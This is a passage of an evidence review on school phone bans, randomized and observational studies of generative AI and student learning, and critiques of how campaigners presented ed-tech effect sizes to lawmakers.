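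Support for the bans was clearest among teachers. Figlio and Özek cite surveys in which 72% of public high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem and 83% of members of the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, backed an all-day ban. Parents were more divided. In a 2024 National Parents Union survey, cited in Education Next's *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?*, 56% said students should sometimes be allowed to use phones at school. Many wanted to be able to reach their children in an emergency. By spring 2026, WTOP reported, parents typically supported bans and students opposed them. These findings are compatible, since a parent can want phones allowed at lunch but put away in class. Still, it is hard to describe the bans as something parents forced on reluctant schools.

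The bans left the school-issued laptop as the main screen in the classroom. Florida's law also required districts to block social media on school internet connections and TikTok on district-owned devices. In Los Angeles, Schools Beyond Screens formed while the phone bans were spreading and focused on the devices that schools hand out. In New York, the activist Leonie Haimson linked the phone ban to AI in a petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*. It called the ban "an overwhelming success" that "came ten years too late", and urged the city not to repeat the mistake.

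### How researchers studied the bans

The petition addressed Zohran Mamdani as mayor-elect, which dates it to the end of 2025. Figlio and Özek had just published what they believed was the first American study able to separate a ban's effects from other causes. Two larger studies followed: *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) and *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026). Both examined lockable pouches, which students seal when they arrive and cannot open until the end of the day. In England, the SMART Schools study had already published *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025).

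None of these studies is a randomized trial. The American ones compare changes over time between groups of schools. If scores rise by three points at schools that adopt a ban and by two at similar schools that do not, the estimated effect of the ban is one point. This works only if scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which researchers check by looking at the years before it. In Florida every school in the district had the same ban, so Figlio and Özek compared schools where students had used phones heavily with schools where they had used them little. The ban should have a larger effect where phone use was heavy, but it also has some effect where use was light, so this comparison probably understates the benefit.

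| Study | Sample | Comparison | Phone use at school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figlio and Özek | One of the ten largest US districts, 2022–23 to 2024–25 | Schools with heavy and light phone use before the ban | Phone signals fell to about a third of their earlier level |
| Allcott and colleagues | Middle and high schools nationwide, up to three years after adoption | Schools with pouches and similar schools without | Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class fell from 61% to 13% |
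| Burland and colleagues | 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools, 2021–22 to 2025–26 | The same, using each student's progress from fall to spring | Phones in use fell by about 20% |
| Goodyear and colleagues | 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 30 English schools | 20 restrictive and 10 permissive schools, without following changes over time | About 40 minutes less in restrictive schools |

The English study provides the weakest evidence about cause and effect, because schools with strict rules may already have differed from the others. The two groups' phone rules also differed only mildly. Nine of the ten permissive schools allowed phones only at certain times or in certain places, and 16 of the 20 restrictive schools let pupils keep phones in their bags.

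### Test scores

Average scores in the Florida district were 2.5 to 3 percentiles higher in the second year of the ban than in the year before it. Scores also rose by most of that amount at schools where the ban had changed less. Figlio and Özek compared the two groups and estimated a gain of 0.6 percentiles, or 1.1 on the spring tests that count toward promotion. The spring gain was 1.3 percentiles in middle and high schools, while elementary schools and girls had no significant gain.

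Allcott and colleagues found an average effect close to zero and ruled out average gains above about 0.008 standard deviations. High school scores rose by 0.024 standard deviations, or about 0.9 percentile points, most clearly in mathematics. Middle school scores fell by about half as much. The researchers suggest that younger students replaced their phones with other disruptive behavior, but call this speculative.

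Burland and colleagues found that pouches added about 0.01 SD a year to students' progress in mathematics and in reading, and 0.0087 SD for the two combined. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to a little above the 50.3rd. Fewer students had a year in which their reading fell far behind, though students who started the year with low scores did not gain more than others. The team also examined the statewide bans of 2025–26 and found gains of similar size, but scores in those states were already following a different trend before the bans began.

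Education Week's headline on this study was *Students Made More Math, Reading Progress After Their Schools Banned Phones*. Five days later, Barshay called the gain "teeny-tiny". Both are accurate. The Harvard team equates the gain to one or two weeks of extra teaching a year, about half the yearly decline in achievement before the pandemic. Thomas Kane, an economist on the team, told Barshay that even a small gain is good value when a pouch costs about $25 and tutoring costs thousands of dollars per student.

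Whether the gains accumulate is unsettled, and it matters more than their size in one year. Burland and colleagues found that the gains continued after the first year, although few schools have had strict bans for long. If the gains do continue, their average over three years should exceed 0.0087 SD, but the upper limit in the other national study is too low to allow that. The two teams used different tests, and only Burland and colleagues included elementary schools, which may explain the difference.

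The more favorable estimate puts a rough figure on "ten years too late". If a student had spent all ten years in schools with pouches, and each year's gain had lasted and added to the next, the total gain would have been 0.087 SD, enough to lift a median student to between the 53rd and 54th percentiles. Eighth-grade scores on the main national test fell by about 0.28 to 0.30 SD between 2013 and 2024, so the bans would have offset less than a third of the fall. Using the estimate from Allcott and colleagues, they would have offset almost none of it.

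The English study found no significant difference in attainment, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. Other research is mixed. In their review, Allcott and colleagues cite improved scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, but no effect in Sweden.

### Attendance, discipline and wellbeing

In Florida, unexcused absences fell by 5 to 10%, almost entirely in middle and high schools. Figlio and Özek estimate that better attendance could explain nearly half of the rise in scores at those schools. The national pouch study found no comparable effect and ruled out an improvement in the overall attendance rate of more than 0.056 percentage points, or about one extra student present in a school of 1,800. That figure covers all attendance, whereas Figlio and Özek saw their clearest effect in unexcused absences.

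Both studies found that suspensions rose at first, by 12% in the first year in Florida and by about 16% in schools that adopted pouches. Much of the increase in Florida was among Black students, whose in-school suspensions rose by about 30%, while white and Hispanic students saw no significant change. The increase mostly faded in the second year, but out-of-school suspensions remained higher in Florida's middle and high schools.

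Self-reported wellbeing followed a similar course. Among students whose schools adopted pouches, it fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year, then rose to 0.16 SD above its starting point by the second year after adoption, a far larger gain than any in test scores. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, suggested in Zaske (2026), *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*, that students may be talking and playing together more at lunch. The later figures come only from schools that adopted pouches early, so they may partly reflect how those schools differ from others. The researchers found no improvement in perceived online bullying or in students' reports of their own attention in class.

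Goodyear and colleagues found no difference in wellbeing between schools with restrictive and permissive phone policies. They ruled out a benefit of three points on a scale from 14 to 70, the smallest difference they considered meaningful. Pupils in restrictive schools used their phones less at school, but their total weekday use was no lower. Pupils who spent more time on their phones overall reported worse mental health, though this is only a correlation.

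Haimson's phrase "overwhelming success" is fair as a description of getting phones out of lessons. It exaggerates the effect on test scores, and wellbeing improved after a difficult first year. When the petition appeared, the only American evidence of this quality was a gain of about one percentile in one Florida district.

### From phones to AI software

A phone in class mostly competes with the lesson, while AI software that a teacher assigns is part of it. Florida's law made a similar distinction by exempting phone use that a teacher directs for educational purposes. Studies of phone pouches therefore don't help predict what happens when a school removes a program like Amira, which first graders read aloud to. The effect depends on what the child does instead. Fifteen minutes of reading to an adult would probably be better than using the program, but spending that time waiting for the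 adult to finish with other children might be worse.

The suspected harm also differs. The worry about phones is distraction, whereas critics of AI worry chiefly about cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do the thinking a person would otherwise do. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may be paying full attention to the task, so the phone results can't show whether that student learns less.

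Schools can enforce a ban on their own premises, but the English pupils' total phone use suggests that a school rule may not change what happens at home. A block on district devices will therefore do little to stop students from using chatbots for homework. The American studies also suggest that removing even a widespread distraction changes average scores by amounts that only very large samples can detect, so a visible jump in New York's test results after one year without student AI is unlikely. Allcott and colleagues suggest that students who lose their phones might turn to games and videos on laptops, though their study did not test this. If students do, the campaigners have a reason to look at school devices next.

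Supporters of the moratorium can reply that schools made the mistake of waiting for proof with phones. By 2015, 67% of American teenagers owned a smartphone, and by 2021, 88% did. The first American study of a statewide ban appeared in October 2025, after children who entered sixth grade in 2015 had finished high school. If schools wait for equally good evidence on AI, another generation of students will pass through before they have it, and by then the software may be built into every textbook and test. A pause would do little harm by comparison, and a district can lift it.

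This is a serious argument, and it holds even if the phone bans did not raise scores by much. It does depend on the pause doing little harm, and so on whether the software was helping anyone. The events of 2023 also show that schools do not always wait. Both cities acted on ChatGPT almost at once, then reversed themselves without having learned how it affected students. Researchers could eventually measure the effects of phone bans because some schools adopted them years before others. New York's moratorium allows no such comparison, so the city could end the year knowing little more about how the software affects students.

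## Experiments on generative AI and learning, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have studied how generative AI affects learning in experiments with high school students, undergraduates and adults. AI usually improved students' work while they had it. Their performance afterwards without it varied much more, from a moderate loss to a large gain. The difference seems to depend mainly on whether students used AI to understand the work or to avoid doing it.

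### A trial in Turkish high school mathematics

The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. A journal published it in 2025 under a more accurate title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

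The classes differed only in the help they had during practice, which the researchers assigned at random. One group had its textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, the same model with longer instructions to ask what the student had tried, give small hints and never reveal the full solution. The instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written.

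The main analysis covered 839 students. These are their average scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences:

| Help during practice | Practice problems, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Students using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, an effect of −0.19 SD, which is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The GPT Tutor group did about as well on the exam as the textbook group.

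Copying explains the lower exam scores of students who used GPT Base better than wrong teaching does. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer, while those using GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and increasingly offered their own attempts. GPT-4, the model behind GPT Base, was unreliable at this kind of mathematics. When the researchers asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems, ten times each, it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, those students should have done worst on exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for errors of logic, by far the most common kind.

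Summaries of the trial tend to leave out two limits. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers from students and was given the correct answer to each problem, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. GPT Tutor's users also learned no more than the textbook group, though they scored more than twice as high in practice. The trial is good evidence that hints are safer than answers, but it gives schools no reason to expect that buying an AI tutor will raise exam scores.

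### Offloading, struggle and what practice is for

A score on assisted work measures the student and the software together. A calculator raises scores on a long-division worksheet whether or not the child can divide, and GPT Tutor raised practice scores from 28 to 65 without raising exam scores. To measure learning, researchers have to test students without the tool, preferably after some time has passed.

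Many evaluations skip this step or can't complete it. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) studied 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs. They gave some of the students access to an AI tutor, and those students' homework scores rose. The evidence on the final exam was weaker because it came from comparing students who chose to use the tutor in different ways. Teachers face the same difficulty. In the NPR/Ipsos poll that Axios cited, 57% said AI makes it harder to gauge what students know.

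The usual explanation for results like those in Turkey is cognitive offloading. Students remember a method better when they have to recall and apply it themselves, and they don't have to do either when a chatbot supplies the answer. Many educators hold that learning requires productive struggle, meaning effort on a problem hard enough to cause errors. Students miss out on that effort if they ask for the solution after their first error.

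Some struggle is unproductive. A student who stares at a problem for half an hour with no idea where to begin learns very little, and a hint would probably help. Some offloading is also harmless. A student writing about the causes of a war can look up a date without missing anything the essay was meant to teach. Offloading becomes a problem when the tool does the part of the work that the student was supposed to practice.

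AI companies accept much of this. Microsoft sells AI to schools, and its 2025 research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, warned that students' higher-order thinking can suffer if they use AI to bypass the struggle that builds a skill. It also described studies in which overdependence on chatbots was associated with poorer memory.

Students are not good at noticing when they have learned less. In the Turkish experiment, the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without the tool. A district that judged these tools by students' opinions would probably rate both too highly.

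### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

An experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont produced nearly the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers chose at random which computer labs allowed AI. Students in those labs had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and about 70% of them used AI. Students in the other labs had the web and the college library.

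Everyone then took a short test without help. The group without AI answered 56% correctly, and the group with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect of 0.28 SD. A week later the researchers tested the students again, without warning and without AI. The lead had shrunk to 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. The group that had used AI also wrote somewhat better essays unaided that day, by 0.24 SD.

Both test results are uncertain. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 SD to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, but a difference as large as the one found there would appear about 7% of the time even if AI had no effect. Still, the AI group did better on both tests and the essays, so a modest gain is the most likely explanation.

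The researchers also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 61% only asked it to explain things or otherwise work with them, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. In the first session, essays from the 9% scored 1.5 SD above those of the group without AI. A week later, writing on their own, these students scored slightly below that group. This fits the Turkish result, but the 9% were only about six students, and they chose how to use ChatGPT.

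Much of the gain may be due to the fixed time limit. Suppose a student has an hour for an assignment, spends half of it reading and half writing, and learns ten facts from each, for a total of 20. A chatbot that explains the reading well might raise the first half to 15 facts and the total to 25. If the chatbot also writes the essay and the student spends the spare half hour reading with its help, the total could reach 30. If the student stops after the first half hour, the total is 15, and a student who never opens the reading learns nothing. The teacher receives the same essay in all three cases where the chatbot writes it.

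Middlebury's students had little else to do in the lab. Those with AI worked for about as long as those without it, but spent slightly less of the time writing and slightly more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes caution that many students probably use AI to save time in ordinary coursework, and that their result does not imply that widespread use would raise learning overall.

### Whether guidance makes the difference

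Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomized trials that compared students who had used AI with students who had never had it, testing them without AI. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.1. The trials covered high schools, universities and medical schools, and two involved younger students.

The largest effects came from small trials, with gains of 0.86 SD among 95 engineering students, 0.67 among 187 dental students and 0.52 among 70 dental students. In the four trials with more than 500 participants, effects ranged from −0.19 to 0.26 SD. Journals are more likely to publish a small study when its result is striking, so the true average gain is probably lower than 0.19 SD.

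Five of the trials compared relatively free use of an AI tool with a version that guided or restricted students. The last two columns give effect sizes in standard deviations, compared with students who had no AI:

| Trial | Students and subject | Guidance or restriction | Free use | Guided or restricted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 in Turkish high schools, mathematics | Hints in place of answers | −0.19 | −0.01 |
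| Hou and colleagues | 95 undergraduates, construction engineering | A structured way of writing prompts | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 at a Munich university, programming | A tutor that gives step-by-step support | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Franco and colleagues | 572 at the University of Nottingham, Esperanto | Written advice on using AI to learn | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 at universities in Berlin, economics | No AI for the first ten minutes | 0.34 | 0.13 |

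Guided students did clearly better in the first two trials. In the other three they did slightly worse, but the differences could be due to chance. Two further experiments found modest benefits from guiding students. Gallegos raised scores by 0.22 SD with written guidance, and Kreijkes and colleagues raised them by about 0.13 SD by having secondary school students take notes alongside the AI. Overall, the evidence favors guidance, but not strongly enough to assume that a product will work because it is called a tutor.

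The Nottingham and Middlebury students both had ordinary ChatGPT, but the Nottingham students gained almost nothing, probably partly because their task was different. Learning a language takes repetition, and the Nottingham students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. The Middlebury students were learning facts and concepts about an unfamiliar topic, and a clear explanation gives beginners much of what they need for that.

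Most of New York's high school pilots, including Edia in mathematics, use guided tools. The Turkish trial suggests that such tools are unlikely to do much harm. It is not yet known whether students will learn more from 20 minutes with Edia than from 20 minutes with a worksheet.

### Physics at Harvard and English in Nigeria

Two projects that built whole lessons around AI tutoring give its supporters stronger evidence. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students solve problems in class instead of mainly listening to a lecture. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that the first-year physics students learned more with the tutor, and in less time.

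This was a demanding comparison because the students without AI were taught by a method that its advocates consider better than lectures. The setting also favored AI. Kestin and colleagues had designed the tutor around principles of good teaching, and the students were highly motivated. The tutor delivered the lesson itself, so students had no separate assignment to hand over to it. The result shows that software can teach physics to well-prepared undergraduates, but it is a poor guide to how a tired 15-year-old will use a chatbot for homework.

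In the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which of 759 secondary school students could attend after-school English sessions, where they used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Students given a place scored 0.24 SD higher than the others on an English test without AI and 0.21 SD higher on their schools' regular end-of-term exam.

The exam result is the more convincing of the two because the schools set that exam as part of the ordinary curriculum. It does not isolate the chatbot's effect, however, because the sessions took place after school with a teacher present. As with Mindspark in Delhi, the extra teaching probably accounts for some of the gain.

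### The MIT essay study

Discussions of AI and the brain most often draw on *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They asked 54 adults to write essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. While the participants wrote, the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps using electroencephalography (EEG). Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT.

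The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of the differences persisted in the fourth session, when they wrote without ChatGPT. The researchers called the effect "cognitive debt", meaning that effort avoided now has to be made up later.

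In a comment on the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praised its ambition but raised serious objections. They calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With only 18 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.65 standard deviations, so all but very large differences would be hard to tell from chance.

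In its analysis of the brain measures, the MIT team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without saying how it selected the pairs. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false positives even when there are no real differences. The team mentioned a correction for this but did not explain clearly how it applied the correction. It also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the counts do not show how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more such connections than the unaided writers.

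The quoting result is easier to believe but less surprising, since people struggle to quote sentences they did not write. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tools, so the result doesn't extend to technology in general. The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about the fourth session. The results section reports that people who had given up ChatGPT quoted more accurately than those who had just started using it, while the discussion section reports the reverse.

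Stanković and colleagues say that lower connectivity could also reflect a shift of attention or lower motivation. The MIT study is therefore some evidence that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT writes part of it. It did not test critical thinking, and it provides no evidence that chatbots damage the brain.

### The claim about critical thinking

Most of the evidence that chatbot users think less critically comes from surveys. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) by Choudhuri and colleagues, one of the larger studies, surveyed 299 students in science and technology subjects, according to a summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). The researchers suggested that students who trust AI and use it routinely may lose the ability to work alone, and so come to depend on it further. They described this cycle as a possibility, and a survey at one point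 in time cannot show that anyone's ability declined. They also found that older and more experienced students were not automatically more careful, which is evidence against the idea that students will learn sensible habits with time alone.

The journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* is investigating a larger study that it published in April 2026. The paper, by S. Baldeo, covered 1,923 American and Canadian adults who did work-like tasks with AI, and the American Psychological Association publicized it. Its title referred to executive function and cognitive harm, but critics pointed out that the experiments had measured only confidence and reliance on AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026).

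Weak research has also circulated on the other side. A meta-analysis of 51 studies that found large benefits from ChatGPT drew more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers, according to TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found*. Its publisher, Springer Nature, then retracted it over discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis, according to Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned*.

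Better evidence comes from experiments that test what adults can do without AI after they have used it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and found that senior lawyers' unaided work improved afterwards while junior lawyers' did not. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found harm overall, but participants who asked for hints did 0.29 SD better on later unaided problems than those who asked for answers.

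These experiments measured skill and persistence, not critical thinking in the broad sense that teachers and parents mean. They support the narrower claim that people who let AI do a task are often worse at it afterwards. The harm seems greater for people who are still learning the skill, as nearly all high school students are.

### Homework outside the laboratory

The largest study of students' unsupervised use of AI tools they chose themselves comes from one county in central China. Strömberg and colleagues combined up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 with a survey that asked when each student had first used generative AI. They compared how scores changed after students started using it with how they changed among students who never did.

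After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores were 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams, 24% lower on the high school entrance exam, and 18% lower on the college entrance exam. About four-fifths of AI users finished homework faster than the fastest students without AI, which suggests they were copying answers, and the exam losses were concentrated among them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well on exams.

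The pattern resembles the Turkish one, but the size of the effect is hard to accept. The loss on monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 8th. The researchers explain that averaging scores across subjects makes the SD unusually small, and that the effect in a single subject is about half as large. That would still move the student to about the 24th percentile, a much larger drop than in Turkey.

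The study was not randomized, and its method cannot account for other changes around the time a student starts using AI. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are losing interest in school or falling behind, and the analysis would then attribute the whole decline to the chatbot. By June 2025 only about a fifth of the students had never used AI, and that small group may have been unusual in other ways. Students also had to recall when they had started, though teachers asked them to check the registration dates in their apps. Unsupervised use probably lowered exam scores in this county, but it is much less certain that the drop was close to 20%.

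An American study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), reached a similar conclusion from records of ALEKS, a practice program that McGraw Hill sells to schools and colleges. It found that students spent less time on mathematics problems after generative AI arrived and remembered less on later supervised questions. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on cognitive offloading, reports that the data covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years and that study time fell sharply on the problems AI could most easily answer. The ALEKS logs were aggregated, so the researchers had to infer AI use from the timing and the type of problem. Four of the study's authors work for McGraw Hill, although the finding does not reflect well on the company's product.

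The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* contrasts the Chinese results with the bank's own work. While its teams were designing pilots like the one in Nigeria, students everywhere were adopting chatbots on their own. A similar contrast applies to the limits in New York and Los Angeles. The strongest evidence of harm concerns students who copy answers from general chatbots, and much of that copying is for homework, which the limits barely affect. Guided tools in supervised classrooms have a better record, but they are easier for a district to block.

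The limits also leave teachers free to use AI, which may harm students. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, has since run an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. FutureEd reported that the draft paper is titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu suspects that teachers accept lesson plans and homework from AI with very little editing, much as students accept its answers.

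### Results from older models

The AI in these experiments was far weaker than what students can use now. The Turkish students had the 2023 version of GPT-4, one of the dental trials used ChatGPT-3.5, and the Middlebury students had GPT-4o. When Contractor and Reyes later sorted the Middlebury conversations, they could use Claude Fable 5.1, a much more capable model.

Some findings are therefore out of date. Current models would get nearly all of the Turkish practice problems right, so students who copied from a plain chatbot would now score close to 100 on them instead of 42. Explanations are also more reliable, which should help students who read them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an early experiment with 274 people, found gains of 17% with hints written by ChatGPT, against about 2% without help. In mathematics, at least, the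 quality of the hints is no longer the main obstacle.

The exam loss, by contrast, came from copying. Students have less reason to check a more accurate chatbot's answers and more reason to ask for them. Some evidence suggests that the model matters less than one might expect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, although both are now old. In China, the estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, even though the available models improved greatly, possibly because students or teachers were adapting.

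### How long researchers followed the effects

The Turkish students took each exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice. Middlebury's follow-up came after one week, and the school exam in Nigeria came at the end of the program. Results over such short periods could understate the harm from copying or overstate the benefit of reading a good explanation, because students may forget more by the end of the year.

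Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. All began with an AI-assisted session, attempting problems before being taught the material. The researchers then randomly assigned some to regular recall practice and let others study with AI as they liked. Those with scheduled practice did better on the final test. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether AI helped, but it suggests that an early gain fades unless someone makes students keep practicing.

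Only the observational studies follow students for years. In the Chinese county, the drop in monthly exam scores reached its full size within about six months of a student's first use of AI, but the drop in entrance exam scores took about two years. New York's technology coalition is to recommend a long-term policy in April 2027, seven months after the start of the moratorium. If the Chinese timing roughly holds in New York, a pilot run throughout those months could reveal an effect on classroom tests, but most of any effect on the broader skills that entrance exams measure would not yet have appeared.

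## How national campaigners used the research, 2025 to mid-2026

Few parents or lawmakers read trials from Peru or Turkey. They learned about the research mostly through a few writers and advocacy groups, who chose which findings to repeat and how strongly to state them. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher who runs an education consulting company, was the most widely heard. His figures concern laptops, tablets and practice software far more than generative AI. Fairplay, a child advocacy nonprofit in Boston, produced the main campaign document on AI.

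### From an essay to the US Senate

Horvath made his case in *The EdTech Revolution Has Failed*, an essay on After Babel, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's website, and then in a self-published book, *The Digital Delusion*. TeachersFirst's *What a viral edtech argument teaches us about media literacy and influence* (2026) attributes the essay's success partly to its title, which stated a firm conclusion although the evidence was mixed.

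On 15 January 2026, Horvath testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Screen Time Hearing*, lists three other witnesses: the psychologist Jean Twenge, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky and Emily Cherkin, a screen-time consultant who later helped write Fairplay's report on AI. Senators of both parties criticized educational technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Committee United in Support of Limiting Kids’ Screen Time* (2026).

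The video of Horvath's testimony drew more than two million views. Chalkbeat found at least one parent taking copies of his book to school board meetings, and a witness before the Maine Legislature quoted the testimony at length. Penguin Random House took on the book for a new edition.

### The effect-size argument

For his central claim, Horvath combined 398 meta-analyses, covering 21,155 studies of educational technology, and found an average effect of +0.29 standard deviations. In *Written Testimony*, he subtracted 0.42, which he described as the average impact of ordinary classroom instruction, and presented the result as a loss. He took the 0.42 figure from John Hattie, an education researcher who has compiled more than 2,100 meta-analyses on every kind of teaching method.

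The testimony printed only the adjusted figures. Adding 0.42 back gives the originals:

| Type of technology, students or subject | Effect before the subtraction (SD) | Effect presented to the Senate (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All educational technology | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| One-to-one laptops | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| Online or distance learning | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Disadvantaged students | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | −0.09 |
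| Tutoring software that adapts to the student | 0.52 | +0.10 |
| Students with learning disorders | 0.47 | +0.05 |

Horvath said in an interview, *What If Ed Tech Does More Harm Than Good?* (Hess, 2026), that more than 95% of the effect sizes in education research are positive, so a school learns very little from knowing that a tool's effect is above zero. He therefore asks whether the effect size exceeds the 0.40 to 0.50 that he regards as typical.

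The premise is sound, but the subtraction is a mistake for any study with a comparison group. Suppose students taught in the ordinary way gain 0.42 SD in a year, and similar students who also use a program gain 0.71. The study reports the difference, 0.29. Subtracting another 0.42 counts ordinary teaching twice and makes the program look harmful, even though its users learned more. The subtraction would make sense only for studies that measured students before and after using a tool, without a comparison group.

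The method turns a gain of 0.37 SD in mathematics in the Delhi trial of Mindspark into a loss of 0.05, although the children who won places clearly outscored those who did not. It would turn the gain of about 0.01 from phone pouches into a loss of 0.41. The statistician Elizabeth Tipton, who is herself skeptical of ed tech, told Chalkbeat that the benchmark is wildly unrealistic. She said that most effects are small in well-designed studies where both groups receive some teaching, and that anything above zero is encouraging.

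The subtraction also does not correct the inflated results that worry Horvath, because it lowers the results of careful and careless trials by the same amount. The usual remedy is to exclude weak studies, but Tipton doubted that anyone could do so from a summary of 398 other summaries, and spoke of "garbage in, garbage out".

Horvath has made much the same complaint about other people's work. In his newsletter, *The Digital Delusion*, Horvath (2026) noted that the average effect in ed-tech meta-analyses had risen from about 0.30 in 2018 to more than 1.00 in 2024, which he thought nearly impossible. He traced the studies behind one meta-analysis from 2019 and one from 2024, and found that the newer one relied mostly on journals with little review, where the reported effects were much larger. Two meta-analyses are a small sample, but the finding is believable and gives readers a reason to distrust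 the 0.29 figure too.

A more defensible version of the argument is that schools might do better to spend their money and time on methods with larger effects, such as explicit instruction (0.64) and guided discussion (0.82), as the book reports. Adam Sparks, who has a stake in the matter because he develops a digital writing tool, replied that a class can use a laptop for explicit instruction or a discussion. Hattie, who supplied Horvath's benchmark, does not support Horvath's use of it. Sparks quoted him in *Edtech is worth fighting for (2 of 2)* as saying that technology has made a difference, and "that is what an effect of 0.3 to 0.5 signifies". Hattie added that a future edition of his work would have no chapter on technology, because the subject is too broad to treat as one thing.

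Horvath is better on particular products and tasks. His table on reading shows a 0.16 SD disadvantage for screens, close to what other researchers have found, and this comparison with paper needs no adjustment. In March 2026 he searched for evidence on i-Ready, the program that Los Angeles schools use, and found no randomized trial, although its maker reports 13 million users. Johns Hopkins University ran two studies in partnership with the company. The reading study found no significant link between using the program and test scores. The mathematics study reported a positive effect, with users improving by 7.8% and other students by 7.0%. Horvath was too quick to call the difference meaningless, since users made about a ninth more progress. But he is right that such a widely used product should have been tested in a good trial.

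### Hours on screens

Horvath told the Senate that more than half of children use a computer at school for one to four hours a day, and that a quarter spend more than four hours on screens there. The source is a 2022 article in an Education Week publication. Education Next gives an average of 98 minutes a day.

Horvath's figures and the 98-minute average can barely both be true. If a quarter of students spent just over four hours and half spent just one hour, those groups alone would bring the average for all students to 90 minutes. The average could be 98 only if nearly everyone were at the very bottom of their range. Horvath's figures probably overstate current use, since schools may have used devices more in 2022 and surveys of this kind depend on people's guesses.

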